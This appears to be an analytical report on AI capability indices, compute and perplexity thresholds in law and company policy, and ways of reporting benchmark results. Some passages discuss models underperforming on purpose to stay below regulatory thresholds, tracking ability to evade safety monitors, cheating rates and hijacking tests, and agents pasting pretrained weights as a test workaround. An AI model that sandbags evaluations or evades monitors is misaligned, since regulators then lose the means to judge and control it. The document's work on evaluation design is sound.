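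The third objection is that a pretraining limit meant to improve safety would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: capability after all training, ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place external auditors inside the companies. His capability measure could be a single-number index such as ECI, and he would add tests for dangers that the index doesn't measure.

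Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, even though training after pretraining might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They worry more about an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better algorithms but don't use them while the limit is in force, so capabilities could jump when someone relaxes or breaks it. They argue that the delay may still be worth having, that most other ways of slowing AI also create some overhang, and that developers could amend the standard as they discovered loopholes.

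A perplexity limit seems most defensible as an early trigger for testing. Developers know a model's perplexity before they begin the later stages of training, so exceeding the limit could oblige them to test whether they can still monitor the model. Staying below the limit shouldn't exempt a model from testing, since o3 would have stayed below it.

### Thresholds in law and in company policies

Existing laws mostly use a cruder number, the amount of computing used in training. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶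 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A 2023 presidential order also used 10²⁶ as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Lawmakers have good reasons to regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't require agreement on a set of tests. But algorithms improve, so reaching the same level of ability takes less computing each year. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

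If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller ones. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them. The European rule also depends less on one number because the Commission can designate other models.

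Developers' safety policies set separate thresholds for each danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one area needs safeguards against that danger before release, however weak it is in the others.

Models that score about the same on a headline test can end up under different rules. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 72.5% and 72.7% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic applied stricter protections only to Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

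One weakness of these policies is that companies write the thresholds and judge their own models against them. "Serious help" is also harder to check than a count of operations. An outside regulator would need access to the model without its safeguards and experts who could judge whether its answers were dangerous.

### When a number becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, so index makers keep questions private. A legal limit on scores would give developers a reason to want low ones instead, and private questions offer little protection against a model that fails on purpose.

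Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer with a model at 62 could train it to decline many of the questions in HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%. A 30-point drop on that test would lower the model's total to 59 without affecting its skill at coding or hacking. A developer could also stay under the limit without deliberately lowering any score, by concentrating on abilities that have little weight in the index.

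Separate thresholds make both tactics harder, but they cost more to run and produce more false alarms. If a regulator used 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 64% of harmless models would fail at least one. If the regulator acted only when a model failed the same test twice, that would fall to about 5%, assuming the errors on the two runs were independent. But a test that caught a dangerous model 90% of the time would then catch it only 81% of the time.

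Delay also keeps new models from hospitals and software defenders who would use them. Some checks can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. A short first round of tests may be enough for a closed model, because its developer can add safeguards or withdraw access if later tests reveal a problem. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, which justifies a longer wait before publishing the weights.

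A regulator could keep costs down by setting thresholds for a capability index and for training compute, then testing any model that crosses either one separately for hacking, biology and other risks of concern. A wrong score would do less damage than if it decided the outcome, because it would only start an investigation. The regulator would still need random checks of models below both thresholds to find any that had deliberately underperformed. For hijacking and cheating, it would do better to choose models by how widely people use them and how much access they have, since a middling index score is no evidence that an agent with access to hospital records is safe.

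## Ways of reporting that keep the differences visible

A regulator who wants separate results for hacking, software or hijacking can already get some of them, because the makers of the main indices also publish narrower scores. The makers could do more, and some of the options would take very little effort.

### Scores for one field at a time

Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and hacking. The first two use a subset of the tests already in the general ECI, so they need no new testing, but the hacking score, the Cyber ECI, required extra benchmarks. Epoch AI used an early version with about fifteen of these extra benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

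Narrower scores are less precise. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI redraws each model's results in a field at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score thousands of times. If a model has only two results, half of the redraws use one test twice and leave out the other, so the interval is wide when the two tests imply very different scores. Epoch AI counts only results between 5% and 95% towards its minimum of two tests per field.

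Artificial Analysis has six indices for particular fields: finance, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. They mostly reweight the same tests. The finance and legal indices have the same six components, and no weight differs by more than five percentage points. If a model scored 20 points higher on the two components that the finance index weights more heavily than on the two that the legal index does, its finance score would be only 2 points above its legal score. The factual questions do cover different subjects, and most of the useful difference between the indices probably comes from them. But the engineering and economics indices give no weight to avoiding hallucination, and none of the six tests whether a model resists hijacking or refuses harmful requests.

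CAISI fits its cyber scale separately from its general one, adding two older hacking tests to the two it currently reports. It also keeps its hijacking and safeguard results separate. This is the most useful of the three arrangements for policy because readers can see a dangerous ability and the protections against it side by side.

A field score narrows the uncertainty about a particular skill, but not by much. Epoch AI's correlations between tests imply, by the approximation used earlier for inferred indices, that knowing one result from the same category leaves about 61% of the spread in another test's scores, while a result from a different category leaves 73%. A score that pools several tests should leave less.

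How the components are displayed also matters. The OECD handbook treats going back to them as a separate step in building an index, and illustrates several ways to show them. One is a spider diagram, which plots each component along its own spoke and joins the points. The resulting shape can mislead because its area depends on the order of the spokes. With four components, scores of 90, 90, 30 and 30 enclose a third more area when the two high scores are neighbours than when high and low scores alternate. A table or bar chart avoids this problem.

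### Leaving some pairs unranked

An index maker can also compare models without averaging their scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. If neither model dominates, the index maker leaves the pair unranked. This method requires no weights, and a strength on one component can never offset a weakness on another.

Charts for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML already apply dominance to cost and accuracy. A line connects the models whose accuracy no cheaper model matches, and a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy can ignore the rest.

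The result is often less clear when there are more components. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on the nine tests in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. The last column gives each difference divided by its standard error, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | +16.5 | 10.6 |
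| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 70.5 | −4.9 | −1.3 |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | +2.1 | 0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6 | 81.0 | +8.6 | 3.8 |
| FrontierScience | 83.0 | 79.0 | +4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 92.9 | 95.5 | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 99.5 | 100.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 97.7 | 96.4 | +1.3 | 0.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.0 | 98.7 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Plain average | 84.5 | 82.2 | +2.3 | |

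Mythos Preview has the higher average, but it leads on five tests and trails on four. Each model leads on one of the two hacking tests. ExploitBench alone accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3 points between the averages. Someone who saw only the averages would miss both a large gap in exploit development and a possible gap in the other direction on hacking challenges.

Most of the nine differences could be chance. Only two exceed two standard errors, a common rough test of whether a difference is real, and both favour Mythos Preview. These results don't show that Mythos Preview is at least as good on the other seven, because a real difference can go undetected. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 12.5 points in GPT-5.5's.

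Results for individual questions could settle some of these cases without new testing. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved about 14 more of them than the other model did. That lead could easily be luck if each model solved many challenges that the other failed, but it would exceed two standard errors if the two models had different results on fewer than about 49 challenges. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) makes the more general point that aggregate scores obscure structure in the pattern of right and wrong answers.

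Four models in CAISI's report have results on all nine tests: GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and the two above. They form six pairs, and the number of pairs that dominance can rank depends heavily on how dominance is defined.

| Rule | Pairs ranked, out of six |
|---|---|
| Compare all nine tests, counting every difference | 1 |
| Compare the averages for the four domains | 4 |
| Compare all nine tests, counting only differences above two standard errors | 5 |

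The first rule gives a silly result for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview leads by 36 points on ExploitBench, but the rule leaves the pair unranked because GLM-5.2 leads by 2.8 points on SMT 2025, a test of 58 mathematics problems. That lead is smaller than the standard error of Mythos Preview's score on the test, which is 3.5 points.

The third rule leaves only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 unranked relative to each other, which seems right because each is clearly better than the other on at least one test. But an index maker who uses this rule should describe the higher-ranked model as "better on some tests and not clearly worse on any", which is a weaker claim than dominance.

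Strict dominance also becomes rarer as an index adds tests. If a model is truly ahead by one standard error on every test, it has an 84% chance of showing a lead on any given test, but only about a 21% chance of leading on all nine. Adding tests of refusal and hijacking would probably leave most close rivals unranked, which would be accurate but not much help to a buyer who has to pick one.

### Minimum scores before any total

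Some individual tests already give a score of zero for a violation. An index maker could go further by setting a minimum score for each safety-critical measure and showing a total only for models that meet every minimum.

Who should set the minimum depends on who would suffer the harm. A company that runs an agent suffers much of the harm if the agent cheats or an attacker hijacks it, so it can sensibly set its own minimums, and a hospital might set stricter ones than a games studio. Misuse mostly harms other people, so a regulator should set the minimum for safeguards against it. Buyers have little reason to insist on strong safeguards against misuse, and index makers have no public mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable.

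A minimum refusal rate would mean little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. The limit would instead have to be a maximum on the dangerous ability.

A model whose true cheating rate is close to the limit will sometimes pass or fail wrongly. Suppose a model passes if it cheats in at most 5% of 500 independent runs. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail about one time in ten, and a model with a true rate of 6% would pass about one time in five. If the second model's developer could repeat the test five times and report only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 67%. Evaluators therefore need to record every attempt.

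A rule with three outcomes would handle these cases better. A model passes if its whole confidence interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is unresolved and evaluators run more tests. Claude Opus 5.5, whose cheating rate has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, would be unresolved at a limit of 5% and pass at 10%. New scenarios would probably settle an unresolved result faster than more runs of the same 25, since a model may behave similarly each time a scenario is repeated.

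The main drawback of this approach is that it withholds the total score of a model that has failed a safety test, when regulators especially need to know how capable the model is. Withholding the total makes sense in a buyer's guide, where a ranking works as a recommendation. An index that tracks progress should keep the score and print the failure next to it.

### Printing the largest residuals

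Index makers could also list the tests on which a model did much better or worse than its index score predicts. Epoch AI's charts for ECI already plot models' actual scores around each benchmark's expected curve, so readers can see the residuals test by test. Turning these into a list for each model would take little extra work.

Older data from Epoch AI contains a difference that such a list could reveal. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5 mini, had ECI scores of 144.3 and 144.1 at their high settings. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%. At their medium settings, they scored 10% and 19%, so the gap is less likely to be luck. On an easier mathematics test, they were only 3 points apart.

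When two models have different ECI scores, readers need the formula. For GPT-5.5, Epoch AI gives an ECI of 158.7, and for WeirdML, Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (158.7 − 145.4))) = 74.3%

GPT-5.5 actually scored 84.9%, according to WeirdML, so its residual is +10.6 points. Claude Opus 4.7, with an ECI of 155.9, was predicted to score 69.9% and scored 76.4%, a residual of +6.5. Both residuals could be off by about a point because the published slope is rounded. If WeirdML is as noisy as Epoch AI assumes a typical benchmark to be, scores scatter around these predictions by about 9 points, so neither residual is strong evidence of a special talent.

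The residuals also depend on the test configuration. In the regular version of WeirdML, a model submits up to five programs and gets back only their accuracy and printed output. In the agentic version, the model can explore the data and train on it before submitting anything. GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% on the agentic version and Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, a gap of 0.4 points compared with 8.5 on the regular version. Measured against the same curve, Opus 4.7's residual would be 18 points and GPT-5.5's would be 14, which reverses their order. A published residual should therefore come with the test configuration.

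A note on what the models did would also be useful. In some of the agentic runs, both models trained a network in advance and pasted its weights into the submission as a long string of text, so the submitted program didn't have to do any training within the two-minute limit. Opus 4.7 did this on five of the 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. The rules allowed it, and it may have made little difference to the scores. But someone studying safety behaviour would want to know about this sort of workaround, and it doesn't show up in a score or a residual.

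The largest residuals tend to come from the luckiest and unluckiest results. Even if a model's 30 residuals are pure noise, there is about a three in four chance that at least one will exceed two standard deviations. Index makers should highlight a residual only when similar tests or repeated runs deviate in the same direction.

### Objections to showing more numbers

Readers given separate results will probably reduce them to a single number anyway. Digital Watch's headline, for example, reduced CAISI's nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro to a lag of eight months. Readers who average the results themselves may use weights that nobody intended. A plain average of CAISI's nine tests gives mathematics a third of the weight and hacking two ninths, only because there are three mathematics tests and two hacking tests. This is a good reason for makers to keep publishing a default total, with its method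 stated, alongside the separate results.

Another objection is that developers can quote selectively from a dashboard, a display of many measures side by side. Z.ai could truthfully advertise that GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview in a mathematics competition, even though the lead is smaller than the error. Developers can also quote selectively from single-number indices, by choosing the index or version that makes their model look best. Dashboard makers can limit the damage by choosing the measures before they see any results and printing the error beside each score. A journalist checking the GLM-5.2 claim would then find the standard error of 3.5 points and the 36-point gap on ExploitBench in the same table. This makes a misleading quotation easier to catch, but some readers will see only the quotation.

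Missing data is a harder problem. In 2025, Epoch AI had 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, so a table of every model against every benchmark would have been about four-fifths empty. A full table for the 264 models and 59 benchmarks in its current index would need 15,576 results. An inferred index can place all these models on one scale despite the gaps, which a dashboard can't do.

Evaluators don't need to fill every cell, though. They could run a small common set of tests on each leading model and leave gaps in the results for older models. Some tests are cheap enough for this. Two full agentic runs of WeirdML cost $179 for GPT-5.5 and $305 for Opus 4.7, but long office projects can cost far more.

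When a result is missing, makers can also publish an estimate labeled as such, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond. This is reasonable when the model has attempted part of the test. But makers should not estimate a hijacking result from a model's ability scores, because ability is a poor predictor of resistance to hijacking. They should mark the result "not tested" in the table, and a buyer whose agent will read untrusted email should treat that as a reason to run the test.
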